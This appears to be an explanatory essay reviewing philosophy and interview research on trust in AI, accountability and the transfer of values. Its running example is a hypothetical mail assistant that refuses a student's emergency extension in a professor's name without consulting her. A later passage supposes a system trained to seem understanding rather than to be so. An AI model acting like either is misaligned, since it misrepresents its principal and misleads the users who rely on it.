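# Accountability, traceability and transferability of values as conditions for trusting AI systems

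## Trust, reliance and the two conditions

Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists all study trust in artificial intelligence (AI), but they do not always mean the same thing by it. Much of their work concerns what must be true of a system, or of the people around it, before anyone should let it decide or act for them. Two conditions come up repeatedly: that somebody must answer for what the system does, and that the system must act on the values of the person it works for. Meeting either condition might make a system more worthy of trust, or it might only make people trust it, which is sometimes dangerous.

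An example illustrates both conditions. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical digital assistant that handles a professor's correspondence while she is away. A student asks for a thesis extension after a family emergency. The professor values consistency and has declined such requests before, so the assistant sends a polite refusal in her name and cites her rules. Had she read the message herself, she would have said yes, because with an emergency this severe her care for the student outweighs the rule. The assistant had her information and her precedents, Hegemann and colleagues write, "but not the values behind them".

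The software found the relevant precedents and wrote a courteous letter, so it did not break down in any ordinary sense. But it is unclear who is accountable for the refusal, which the student received in an email from a professor who never saw it. A company built the assistant (the developer), the university perhaps put it into service (the deployer), and the professor switched it on (the user). Each can blame the others. It is also unclear why the system did not pick up the professor's values when it had her past decisions to learn from.

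### Trust and reliance

Psychologists most often use a definition of trust from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. Being vulnerable means having something to lose. Trust is the willingness to take a risk, so a person can trust without yet taking one.

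Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust from cooperation and predictability. An employee may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming her. Predictability is not enough for trust either. A boss who always "shoots the messenger" is predictable, so nobody will risk bringing him bad news. An assistant that refused every extension would be predictable in the same way.

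Philosophers ask how trust differs from reliance. In Richard Holton's account, to rely on something happening is to plan on it, which one can do while having doubts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most philosophers take trust to be reliance "plus some extra factor", but they disagree about the factor. Annette Baier distinguishes the two by the reaction that would fit if things went wrong. Someone is disappointed when their alarm clock fails, but may feel betrayed, or at least let down, when a friend fails them, because they were counting on the friend's goodwill. Other candidates for the extra factor include a moral commitment by the person trusted and an expectation of shared values, norms or interests.

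These two traditions together give a workable pair of definitions. Trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, based on expectations about its competence and its intentions or commitments. Reliance is acting on the expectation that something will work, with no belief about goodwill or commitment. (Philosophers dispute whether a machine can be the object of anything more than reliance.)

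Engineers distinguish trust from reliance differently than philosophers do, which causes much confusion. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a much-cited review, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and treats reliance as a behaviour. This definition does not include goodwill, so a philosopher would regard much of what it counts as trust in an autopilot as an expectation behind mere reliance. A finding that people "trust" a system in the engineers' sense may therefore be weak evidence of whether they trust it in Baier's sense.

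### Why trust and trustworthiness come apart

Even within psychology, "trust" refers to several things. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of the psychological research, distinguishes four of them.

| Term | Meaning | The mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Actual trustworthiness | Having the characteristics that make something worthy of trust | The assistant really does answer students as it should |
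| Perceived trustworthiness | Appearing to someone to have those characteristics | The professor thinks that it does |
| Trust as an attitude | Willingness to rely on something when the outcome is uncertain | The professor would be willing to leave it in charge of her mail |
| Trusting behaviour | Conduct that reflects the attitude | She turns on automatic replies and goes away |

In the classic model, each row leads to the one below it. A system's real qualities influence people's impressions of it, those impressions produce an attitude, and the attitude produces conduct. But each step only loosely determines the next.

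People form views of one another's competence and morality from minimal cues, and irrelevant features such as good looks can mislead them. Everett and colleagues argue that people judge AI in the same way. Their impression of a system may therefore not match its real qualities, and an engineer can make a system safe and reliable but cannot make people trust it. Interpretability research, for example, tries to make a system's internal processes understandable. The evidence is mixed on whether people trust a system more when they can inspect it, though one would expect them to.

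Inconsistent use of the word "trustworthiness" makes this gap harder to see. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences, points out that researchers use the word both for an objective attribute of a system and for a user's perception of it. Policy documents also use the word for a list of desirable properties. According to *Update Opacity* (2026), European policy and related standards count transparency, privacy, human oversight and accountability as parts of trustworthy AI, alongside reliable performance.

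Such lists are useful to regulators, but they settle by definition what should be an open question. If accountability is part of what "trustworthy" means, an accountable system counts as more trustworthy before anyone has examined what accountability does. The lists also draw on ideas from particular societies. *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (2025), a study of concepts of trust among Africans, traces constructs such as fairness, accountability and transparency to the practices and values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and warns that they may not be universal. It is safer to use the plainer meaning, that a system is trustworthy if it is worthy of trust, whether or not anyone trusts it.

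The step from impression to attitude is also uncertain, partly because people differ in their general propensity to trust. Mayer and colleagues describe this propensity as one that a person carries from one situation to the next and that operates before they know anything about the other party. Two professors could rate the same assistant as equally capable and still differ in their willingness to let it handle the inbox unsupervised. Many questionnaires blur impression and attitude by mixing questions about whether a system is reliable with questions about whether people trust it. Everett and colleagues doubt that researchers can, or even should, separate the two completely.

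Trust and reliance can each occur without the other. Lee and See note that operators may trust an automated system but leave it off because they have no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. *Trust Us*, a paper that tries to reconcile the two most cited definitions of trust, also includes perceived risk. In its model, people weigh trust as an attitude against the risk they perceive, and the result is trust as an intention. A professor could therefore think well of her assistant but still keep it away from examination appeals because of the risk she sees.

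There is less research on the opposite pattern, use without trust. Everett and colleagues cite a cross-cultural experiment in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either. Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people may have to rely on a system they do not trust highly. If the professor's department routed all student mail through the assistant, her continued use of it would be almost no evidence that she trusted it.

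In practice, trust and reliance should fit the system. Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. In their example of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. As an example of distrust, they describe operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

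Calibration can also be too coarse. Trust usually takes the form "A trusts B to do X", and the professor may have good reason to trust her assistant to arrange meetings but no reason to trust it with requests for leniency. A single overall level of trust would be too high or too low for one of these tasks.

Raees and Papangelis adopt a definition of appropriate reliance that applies to single decisions. People rely on a system appropriately when they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. A user who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will do well on average even without that ability. Neither trust scores nor a simple count of how often the user agreed with the system can show whether the user has it. Their search for studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively produced 729 results, of which 22 qualified, a small number for a field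 that has spent years measuring trust.

### Performance trust and moral trust

Someone who asks whether to trust a system may only want to know whether it works. Everett and colleagues call this performance trust, meaning trust in a system's reliability and ability. Moral trust is the expectation that the system will be ethical and sincere, follow moral norms and not deceive. A system can earn one without the other. For example, it may be capable but deceptive, or designed with good intentions but constantly wrong. Moral trust in this sense is a psychological fact about the user. It requires people to evaluate the system as if it were a moral agent, whether or not it is one.

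The distinction predicts some reactions that performance alone would not. People strongly distrust the use of autonomous weapons in military strikes, even though weapons with better sensors could outperform soldiers, largely because they regard the weapons as less moral. The relative importance of performance and morality also depends on the system's job. In one study of 20 AI systems that Everett and colleagues report, performance was the stronger indicator of overall trust for a tool like Google Maps, and morality was the stronger one for autonomous killer drones. A mail assistant probably belongs between them, because losing a message is a failure of performance but turning away a student in trouble seems to be a moral one.

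The assistant told no lies. Consistency is a respectable principle, and many fair-minded people would have enforced the deadline. But an assistant could satisfy every general norm of ethics and sincerity and still rank consistency above care, when this professor ranks care higher.

Mayer and colleagues come closer to the difficulty. They attribute perceived trustworthiness to ability, benevolence (wanting to do good to the person who trusts) and integrity, which they define as adherence to principles that the trustor finds acceptable. This still falls a little short, since the professor may find a principle acceptable without giving it the same weight. Hegemann and colleagues, whose main work is a questionnaire on how far users see a system's values as matching their own, observe that people can trust an agent and work well with it while it pursues outcomes they would not endorse.

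### The two conditions, and what they are conditions for

Accountability requires that people can trace what a system does to identifiable persons or organisations who must answer for it. Transferability requires that the user's own values carry over to the system.

Accountability here is a relation in which one party must explain its conduct to another, who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Traceability means having records and roles that lead from the refusal to someone the student can complain to, which makes the relation usable when a machine stands between the two parties. "Transferability of values", which is not an established term, covers whether a person's values can carry over to an AI system, either in that person's view or in the system's conduct. The professor's case shows how far these may differ, since she may well believe that the assistant thinks as she does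 until the student's complaint arrives.

Each condition can apply to whether people feel trust or to whether their trust is warranted. In the first sense, accountability means that people will not trust a system unless they believe somebody answers for it. In the second, it means that they should not trust the system unless somebody actually answers for it, whatever they believe.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy further distinguishes two ways in which trust can be warranted. Trust is justified when it is rational, for instance because it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded when the trusted party is in fact trustworthy. If the professor reads every draft for a month, finds nothing to correct and then lets the assistant send mail unsupervised, her trust is justified, but whether it is well-grounded depends on how the assistant will handle a kind of request that did not come up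 that month.

Outward signs of trustworthiness can mislead users. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) distinguishes three ways in which users defer to a system's output. In uninformed deference, they accept it because that is easiest. In informed deference, they have reliable signals that it deserves acceptance. In misinformed deference, the signals are misleading, so even a careful user relies on the system without good grounds. The professor who never looks at her settings is an example of uninformed deference. Her deference would be misinformed if the assistant displayed a "match with your values" score that measured only how closely its letters copied her style.

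Both conditions can be faked in this way. A company can put a contact address and a certification badge on a product that nobody will answer for, and Everett and colleagues warn that developers could misuse labels for "trustworthy" AI like this. They conclude that it matters more for AI to be trustworthy than for people to trust it. Real accountability may also do nothing for users' confidence if they have never heard of the strict legal duties a developer bears. With values, Hegemann and colleagues raise the possibility that a system trained to score well on users' impressions would learn to appear understanding rather than to understand. The professor would then trust her assistant more even though it served her students no better.

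## Trust in the machine or in the people behind it

Some philosophers would say that the professor never trusted her assistant. In their view, people can rely on a machine but cannot trust it, because trust requires something in the other party that no machine has. Any trust would then have to go to the people who build and run the AI system. People with no philosophical training sometimes talk the same way. In *Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust*, Sheir, Manzini and colleagues (2024) interviewed developers and members of the public about robots. When the conversation turned to what would make a robot trustworthy, many of them discussed who would be accountable for it.

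### The argument that people can only rely on AI

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues against a proposal by the European Commission's expert group on AI that people should be able to trust the technology itself as well as the organisations around it. Its argument, together with the accounts of trust it draws on, has four steps.

1. Trust is reliance plus something more. The trusted party must have goodwill towards the person who trusts it, or a commitment to them, or responsibility for what it does.
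2. AI systems have no goodwill, make no commitments and bear no responsibility.
3. So people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them.
4. The people and organisations that build and run AI systems can have goodwill, commitments and responsibility. So trust, where there is any, belongs to them.

Ryan breaks trust into five components and accepts that AI can meet three of them. Someone who trusts is confident that the other party will do a certain thing, believes it is competent to do so, and is vulnerable if it does not. Passengers can feel confident in a self-driving car, for example, the car can be competent, and the passengers are vulnerable if it fails. In his view, AI does not meet the other two components, which are the possibility of betrayal and the right kind of motive.

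Ryan illustrates Baier's contrast between disappointment and betrayal with a lift that is out of order, a computer that will not start and a dog that tears up the couch. Each disappoints its owner or user without betraying them. He borrows another case from Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The staff can predict his behaviour and plan around it. But if they know his motive, he can only disappoint them, not betray them, because they never trusted him.

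Baier and Karen Jones hold that trust requires goodwill, which the employer lacks. Jones adds that the trusted person must be moved to act by the thought that someone is counting on her. A partner who stays faithful because she dreads looking for somewhere else to live does not meet this standard, and neither does an AI system. Ryan says that engineers may give an AI system goals and imitations of emotion, but it feels nothing, so nothing matters to it, including the fact that someone depends on it. He asserts this more than he argues for it, but his critics' case does not depend on machines having feelings.

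For Katherine Hawley, a trustworthy person avoids unfulfilled commitments by choosing her commitments carefully and working diligently to keep them, whatever her motives. Reliability alone does not make someone trustworthy. If a man buys coffee at the same shop every morning without having committed to it, the owner cannot call him untrustworthy when he stops. A machine does not literally commit to anything either, so on a plain reading of Hawley, it cannot be called untrustworthy when it stops behaving reliably.

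Other accounts, which Ryan calls normative, concern what the trusted party ought to do. That party must understand what someone has entrusted to it, be free to refuse if the task is wrong, and be an appropriate target for blame if it lets the person down. Ryan imagines a friend who confides that he has a kidnapped politician in his basement. It is right to go to the police, even though this breaks the friend's trust. An AI system cannot take blame in this sense. Ryan fears that people who call AI trustworthy will let its makers escape responsibility. He also rejects the suggestion that learning machines leave a responsibility gap, where no human seems to meet the conditions for being responsible.

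The remaining candidates for trust are the makers and operators. Ryan argues that eBay's users rely on its website and recommendation algorithms but trust the company or its staff. A passenger who gets poor service on a flight can resent the airline without resenting any particular steward, so it would be odd to single out the airline's software.

The first step lists three alternatives, so a critic needs to show only that AI can have one of them, or something close enough to it. Commitment is the natural one to choose, because Hawley has already dropped any requirement about what goes on in the trusted party's mind.

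### Functions in place of goodwill

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, object that Ryan's argument treats human beings as the model for everything that people might trust. They quote Simon Blackburn's remark that we often trust people without knowing much about their psychology, as long as they have traits that will get the job done. It also seems to make sense to ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, and the answer would not change if the car turned out to have no will of its own. Ryan can reply that this question is really about reliability, and both sides rely mostly on intuition here.

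Simion and Kelp make more progress when they try to extend Hawley's account to machines. A cancer-detecting system might count as committed to doing whatever its design specifies. But suppose the design leaves out the most common kind of tumour, or makes the system crash whenever it encounters one. The system would still keep every commitment, and so count as just as trustworthy as one that works. Hawley's account also allows a person to be trustworthy by taking on no commitments. That may suit a cautious colleague, but a self-driving car with no commitment to transport anyone would hardly be trustworthy.

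Their own proposal is that trustworthiness is a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and that a machine's obligations come from its functions. Its design function comes from its maker's intentions. Its etiological function is something that earlier things of the same type did that benefited people, and that helps to explain why such things still exist. Cutting is the etiological function of knives, just as pumping blood is that of hearts. Where the two kinds of function conflict, the etiological function overrides the designer's intentions. The cancer detector that misses common tumours therefore breaks an obligation even though it follows its design perfectly, because finding tumours is why cancer detectors exist.

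Under one definition, an AI system is maximally trustworthy with regard to some task if and only if it has a maximally strong disposition to meet the obligations its functions give it for that task. The closer it comes to that maximum, the more trustworthy it is. Calling a system trustworthy without naming a task means that it comes close enough to the maximum on enough tasks, with the context of the conversation determining how close and how many. For example, someone who recommends a "trustworthy mail assistant" presumably expects it to succeed nearly every time at each of sorting, drafting and scheduling.

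Simion and Kelp's account also explains why a property belongs on the official lists for trustworthy AI, which the lists themselves leave out. A property belongs there when a system of that type needs it to fulfil its function. A credit-scoring system needs to be explainable, for example, because people who are turned down need to know why so that they can improve their score. A tumour detector has less need to be, because most patients would understand little of how it works however much anyone explained. *Beyond the algorithm*, a later contribution to the debate, praises the account for distinguishing trustworthiness from mere reliability while treating goodwill as something that strengthens trustworthiness but is not necessary to it.

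Kelp and Simion (2024) argue in *Trustworthy AI* that an AI system may be able to betray people. They answer their critics with an example from Hawley, in which a man named John brings extra sandwiches to work every day. His colleagues may predict that he will do so tomorrow and feel disappointed if he does not, but they have no right to expect it of him, so he would not betray them by stopping. On this reading, reliance is expecting that something will happen, whereas trust is expecting it of someone because a norm requires it. Norms also apply to AI systems, since there are facts about how a tumour detector ought to work, so people can have the second kind of expectation about an AI system too.

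This argument moves too quickly from a standard for how a thing should perform to a duty that one party owes another, and betrayal seems to need the duty. There are also facts about how a heart ought to work, but a man whose heart fails has no complaint against it. Dong-yong Choi, another critic, doubts that a function creates an obligation at all. Kelp and Simion reply that the obligation holds only when the item is functioning normally in normal conditions, so a satnav that nobody ever installs does nothing wrong. That reply narrows the obligation but does not explain why a function should bind a device as a promise binds a person.

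Kelp and Simion's argument from ordinary speech is stronger. People say that they trust their own car, which is nearly new and well maintained, and distrust the neighbour's, which has not passed a safety test in years. If Ryan is right, all these people are mistaken about their own attitudes. Kelp and Simion also argue that people need to be able to trust AI. AI systems now diagnose some cancers much better than doctors do, so patients who refuse to trust them may come to harm, and a theory of trust should explain how trusting them could be rational. Ryan could accept that the systems benefit patients and recommend relying on them without trusting them. Kelp and Simion reply that people may refuse to rely on what they do not trust, but that is a claim about psychology and does not show that a machine is the right sort of thing to trust.

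The account faces a more serious difficulty with systems that work against their users. Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, doubts that it extends beyond cases like the tumour detector, whose function is to represent the world correctly. The function of YouTube's recommender system is to keep people watching. It could do this perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories, and would then seem to count as maximally trustworthy. Kelp and Simion partly agree. They consider such a system trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching, but not when it comes to preventing conspiracy theories, which is not part of its function.

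The reply is consistent, but it leaves out what most users want to know. A mother who asks whether she can trust the recommender with her teenage son is not asking whether it will hold his attention. *Virtues for AI* compares the merits of present AI systems to the virtues of a knife rather than those of a knight. It finds something similar in Simion and Kelp's account, since a knife's quality doesn't depend on who is holding it.

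### Roles, habits and evidence

Rune Nyrup raises the same objection as Carter but keeps the idea that trustworthiness means fulfilling obligations. As Sheir and colleagues summarise his view, these obligations should come from the role a system plays in a social practice, because fulfilling a function may not serve a user's fundamental interests. A diagnostic system, for example, takes part in medicine and so inherits some of the obligations of those who diagnose.

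Nyrup's account can explain why the refusal by the professor's assistant was a failure of trustworthiness even though nothing had malfunctioned. The assistant fulfilled what is perhaps its function, clearing the inbox. But its role is closer to a secretary's, and a good secretary would have brought an appeal from a student in an emergency to the professor before answering it. Roles also need enforcement. A secretary who keeps turning students away in her employer's name will be reprimanded and may lose her job, but the assistant has nothing to lose, so someone else has to notice that it is playing its role badly and correct it.

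Lewis and Marsh (2022), in *What is it like to trust a rock?*, are impatient with this dispute. People already use trust as a rule of thumb with AI, whatever philosophers think, so they think it sensible to help people trust well. On their functional account, as Sheir and colleagues describe it, a system is trustworthy if it has some combination of competence, predictability, integrity and willingness. Each feature adds to its trustworthiness, but none is essential. People similarly talk of trusting animals and young children without supposing that they are full moral agents.

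Ryan has already answered a similar proposal, Mark Coeckelbergh's suggestion that people can have a "quasi trust" in machines that appear to them as social others. Ryan replies that this is simply misplaced trust, but he is too quick to dismiss the habit. If people will trust machines anyway, telling them to stop is unlikely to protect them. Lewis and Marsh start from the observation that people do trust machines, but this cannot show which machines deserve it, and a persuasive system could score well on every feature users can see.

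Reliabilist philosophers hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (Ferrario, 2024) applies this view to AI. In this account, a system S has an actual level of trustworthiness at time t, written Tw_S(t), which combines the levels of properties such as accuracy, fairness and security. This level changes after launch because the world changes, for instance when doctors begin to prescribe new drugs. The designers can only estimate it by testing. A user has a credence, which is a belief held with a certain degree of confidence, that the system is worthy of trust. The credence is justified if and only if it comes from a way of assessing the system that tends to produce a high proportion of credences matching the actual level.

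A physician who always checks the scan, compares it with similar fractures and reads a colleague's notes before accepting an AI system's finding may have justified confidence in the system. A physician who is equally confident because the software looks professional does not, even if the system is excellent. Ferrario objects that Ryan applies expectations from human relationships to a quite different setting without showing that they fit there.

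Ryan could accept nearly all of this as a good theory of when to rely on a machine. Applying it also means relying on people. As Ferrario points out, users cannot run thousands of penetration tests (simulated attacks on a system's security) before each decision. Nor can they inspect the data to see whether a system is fair. They can use certificates from auditors and regulators, but their confidence in the machine then depends on whether those people did their work honestly, which is a matter of trust even in Ryan's sense.

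Several writers look for a middle position. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, argue that if trust is only well-founded prediction, trustworthy AI is hard to tell from reliable AI, and if trust needs motives and goodwill, "trustworthy AI" looks like a category error. Materne, Canali and Chiffi (2025), in *Trust in Medical AI*, respond by separating two notions of trust with a common core of reliance, vulnerability and ethical principles. Trust between humans adds goodwill and moral obligation to this core, while trust between a human and an AI system adds respect for human autonomy, transparency and fairness. They have in mind apps that people with diabetes use to manage their condition, one of which measures blood sugar and delivers insulin automatically. A patient with such an app has a great deal at stake, so it seems inadequate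 to describe her attitude to it in the same words as her attitude to a lift. But anyone who gives human–AI trust its own definition concedes that it is not the trust Ryan was talking about.

Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, describe a "duality" of two attitudes in trust in technology, where people rely on the system and trust its supplier. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* similarly treats talk of trusting an AI tool as a metaphor for trusting those who design or use it. Fei Song's *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023) counts AI as trustworthy when the technology is reliable and the other agents involved are trustworthy. Kelp and Simion have a good objection to Song. A network can treat a group unjustly even if every machine in it is reliable and every person means well, as in cases of systemic racism, so checking each part separately is not enough.

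### Why tracing would become a condition of trust

If Ryan's argument is sound, trust takes the form "A trusts B to do X", where B must be a person or an organisation. A user who cannot find any such party behind an AI system may still sensibly rely on the system, but has nobody to trust. On this view, being able to trace a decision to someone is necessary for trust in the strict sense, as well as reassuring.

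The tracing can end with an organisation rather than a named engineer. Ryan discusses Margaret Walker's idea of default trust, in which people trust a whole setting, such as a city or a department store, without first singling out anyone in it. He allows that this trust may go to the organisation as a whole. A patient can trust a hospital without knowing who maintains its software, but the hospital must owe her something and be able to answer for the software's mistakes.

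Tracing an AI system to its maker identifies someone people might trust, but it doesn't establish whether the maker deserves that trust, since the maker may be dishonest.

Potter's sexist employer is entirely traceable, and his staff know which law he is afraid of. If he behaves well only out of that fear, they rely on him but do not trust him. The same must hold for a company that builds safe AI only because it fears being sued. Duenser and Douglas point out that formal controls can also lower people's opinion of the party under control, because good conduct starts to look like a response to the controls. On the goodwill account, then, strict penalties could make companies safer to deal with without giving anyone a reason to trust them. Hawley's account is more favourable to accountability, since a company that keeps its commitments out of fear still keeps them. Whether accountability can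 ground trust, or only a second layer of reliance, depends on which account is right.

If Simion and Kelp are right instead, tracing matters less for trust. A tumour detector of unknown origin could be trustworthy if it reliably found tumours. Patients would still want somebody to complain to, but for protection from harm rather than as a condition of trust.

### The Bristol interviews

Sheir and colleagues at the University of Bristol interviewed people between August 2021 and November 2022, before chatbots were in general use. They were interested in machines whose behaviour changes as they learn from their surroundings. Past performance is a weaker guide to how such machines will behave, so users might need something more like the trust they give to people.

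The study was part of a research network on trustworthy autonomous systems. The researchers recruited academic and commercial developers within the network by email and word of mouth, then asked them to suggest colleagues. They recruited end users and other interested parties through social media and the network's contacts. The interviews followed a topic guide, but participants could bring up other topics.

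The participants discussed three kinds of robot as concrete examples: swarms of small robots that store and fetch objects, soft robots that grip things of different shapes, and drones that deliver parcels. The researchers chose these to cover a range of predictability, uncertainty and consequences of failure. The end users and other non-developers could watch a short video about one of the three, such as one showing a swarm handling coats in a theatre-style cloakroom.

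The researchers coded the transcripts in several passes and found five ways of reasoning about trust, which they matched to accounts in the philosophical literature.

| Account | What trust rests on | How it came up in the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Evidence of past performance, or an understanding of how the thing works | One person would watch a delivery drone like a hawk at first and then relax |
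| Affective | A belief in the other party's goodwill, or warm feelings towards it | One person thought it dangerous to make robots cute, with a bear-shaped care robot as the example |
| Credentialist | Reputation or qualifications | One person wondered whether to trust a health service drone more than a military one |
| Norms-based | Shared rules about how people behave in a given setting | One person trusted the theatre to provide good service, and said that the robots did not come into it |
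| Relational | An identifiable party that answers for the machine and protects one's interests | One person would accept a robot cloakroom that promised a new coat if anything went wrong |

People often mixed trust in the machine with trust in the people behind it, and the same fact could make one person trust a machine more and another trust it less. One developer would rather leave a coat with robots than with a human attendant, because robots do not go through pockets. The developer saw little need for goodwill in a machine that has no motives and so cannot have bad ones. An end user found machines unsettling for much the same reason. In this user's view, people usually want something, and one can work out from that what they will do, but no one knows what a drone wants.

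The relational passages come closest to Ryan's argument. One interviewee described a week when somebody kept flying a drone over the fields behind the house. The interviewee could not tell whether they distrusted the drone or its operator, but disliked being unable to see who was flying it. Another complained of the "facelessness" of the places where personal data ends up. Few interviewees thought a machine could bear responsibility itself. One compared robots to working animals, whose owners are liable when the animals misbehave, and asked what sanctions there could be for a robot. The comparison is relevant to Lewis and Marsh's point about trust in animals, since people who trust a neighbour's dog may also be counting on the neighbour.

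The same interviewee imagined a theatre where staff tell arriving visitors that robots will look after their coats, and that the theatre will buy them a brand-new coat within ten days if something goes wrong. The interviewee would agree at once, having nothing to lose, and explained, "I'm not trusting the robots; I'm trusting the human operator of the robots", because the operator had made an explicit promise.

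The theatre's promise to pay for lost coats shifts the visitor's trust from the robots to the theatre. Before the promise, the visitor is vulnerable to the robots. Afterwards, the robots can lose the coat without costing the visitor much, and the remaining risk is that the theatre will not pay. The promise is also the kind of commitment Hawley's account requires, and the theatre is a party that can make one. Even if the robots lost one coat in ten, the visitor's trust in the theatre would still be well placed if the theatre always paid, though the bills would give it a reason to buy better robots.

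The promise works because a coat can be replaced. It would work less well for a coat that belonged to one's late father. Other interviewees talked about drones injuring pedestrians, and money compensates poorly for an injury. One of them, thinking of a broken hip, wanted a trusted organisation to pursue the claim and did not care how the companies involved divided the blame. This interviewee would still be trusting an identifiable party, but one that acts for the victim and did not make the machine.

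Sheir and colleagues conclude that the most important requirement for trust is the accountability of AI developers, which depends on identifiable moral agents and "perceived value alignment". Their quotations suggest that accountability extends beyond developers. The promise about the coat comes from an operator. An interviewee who discussed drone accidents thought it unreasonable to go back to the person who wrote the code and wanted the company as a whole to pay. Developers often placed responsibility on the people who used their work. Several said that they could vouch for a component within the limits they had tested, and that those who deployed it must answer for the rest, although one worried about building drones that others might turn into weapons.

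Sheir and colleagues use "value alignment" in an unusual sense, to mean a user's perception that a wider system of companies, insurers, regulators and courts is protecting his or her interests. A cloakroom visitor could have that perception while believing that the robots had no values at all, so the finding is not evidence that people want machines to share their values. Direct support for value alignment in this sense is also slight. An interviewee who spoke for the insurance industry described insurance as a promise to put people back where they were before an accident, and an end user said that applications should be made with people's best interests in mind. A developer asked which values should influence the models, which is a different question. Sheir and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data on what would count as a credible signal that someone is acting in the user's interest.

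The sample was small and unusual. The table of participants lists 11 end users, 8 developers and 1 other stakeholder, and the reported shares, 80% male and 85% white, fit this total of 20 exactly. The labels on the quotations probably have gaps in their numbering. They run up to D12 for developers and EU12 for end users, which could mean as many as 25 participants, but the quotations come from only 8 different developers and 10 different end users. Many participants came through a network devoted to trustworthy machines and may have thought about accountability more than most people do. The researchers say they do not regard the views as representative of the public.

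However, they treat the number of coded passages as a sign of importance. The norms-based and relational accounts received the most, which they take as evidence of how much human relationships matter to trust. But this count also rises when an interviewee is talkative or when the questions steer towards a subject, and the topic guide asked about ethical concerns. The interviewee with the cloakroom promise supplies seven of the article's quotations, all under those two accounts. The interviews are good evidence that some people reason this way, and of why they do, but they cannot show how common this reasoning is or whether people who demand an accountable party would actually refuse to use a machine without one.

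### Childbirth care and African concepts of trust

In the Oxford study *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and ethical design*, Dlugatch, Georgieva and Kerasidou (2023) interviewed 17 people in England who were pregnant or had given birth in the previous two years. They asked about software that uses a baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions during labour to estimate the risk of serious harm. Experts often disagree about such readings and sometimes contradict themselves, so there is room for improvement. None of the participants had received care with the software, and the interviewer described it only briefly at first to see which concerns they would raise unprompted.

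Almost all the interviewees preferred the software to be developed by a university rather than a private company, because they thought a university would care about mothers' health and a company about profit. Many added that if the National Health Service (NHS) were already using the software, they would assume someone had checked it. When asked whom they would believe if the software and the clinician disagreed, the great majority chose the clinician, who could see them, knew their history and could talk things over with them.

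Like the Bristol interviews, this treats the machine as an extension of some institution. But the mothers and birth parents talked mainly about what motivates an institution, and less about who would pay or take the blame afterwards. That is closer to Baier's goodwill than to the cloakroom promise. Having a human in charge was not always enough for them either. One woman had agreed a plan with several junior doctors, but a consultant who had never met her overruled it, apparently because of hospital policy. Somebody was clearly responsible for that decision, but she did not feel that anyone had made it in her interests.

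The same woman gave a reason not to base trust wholly on the makers. She would trust a university's ethics more than a company's, but she said the university's data would be no better if the records behind the software served Black and ethnic minority women badly. Several others, including some outside the groups at risk, would call a tool trustworthy only if it worked equally well for all groups, so the machine's qualities mattered to them in their own right.

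The study's setting may have influenced participants to favour universities. The interviewer came from Oxford, the study was part of the project developing the software, and one participant praised "university researchers like yourself". Dlugatch and colleagues note that people who volunteer for university research may favour public institutions, though they cite other research that found the same preference.

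*Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* reports a survey of 157 people from 25 African countries who study AI or work with it or near it. Most had links to workshops on trust and AI in Namibia and Ghana, and 90% had university degrees, so the survey, like the other two studies, does not represent the general public. Respondents strongly agreed that accountability matters more than security and tended to disagree that accurate results matter more than accountability. Those with postgraduate degrees were less inclined to put accountability first.

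Many respondents described trust in terms of good intentions, honesty and having someone's best interests at heart. One described it as faith that others will do their best even if the outcome disappoints. This fits an African philosophical tradition in which trust is mutual and the person who trusts need not be sure of the other's ability, only that the other means well and will try. If trust is like this, a highly accurate machine is an even worse candidate for it than Ryan supposed, because its only qualification is accuracy.

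Trust in a medical AI system may also depend on the patient's relationship with the person using it. Of the 111 respondents living in Africa, 76 said they would trust AI in medical settings, such as a system their local doctor used, compared with 16 of the 46 living elsewhere. One suggested explanation is that respondents living at home have a long-standing connection with their local doctor. Another is that those living abroad know more about racial discrimination in medicine. The survey cannot separate these explanations.

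Some of the answers also count against Ryan. Forty-eight responses explicitly allowed the trusted party to be something other than a human, with phrases such as "human or machine", while 29 mentioned only people. Language may have influenced these answers, since the Yoruba word translators use for trust means dependability, which is much closer to what English-speaking philosophers call reliance. The questionnaire may also have influenced them, because respondents had already answered three sets of questions about AI before this one.

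## Accountability: who must answer for what an AI system does

The people in these interviews and surveys often asked for accountability, but they meant different things by it. Some wanted compensation, while others may have meant a public explanation.

The definition of accountability used so far comes from research on government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European Union institutions, Bovens complains that people use the word for almost anything good about an organisation. In his own definition, one party, the actor, must explain and justify its conduct to another, the forum, which can question and judge it. The actor may also face consequences.

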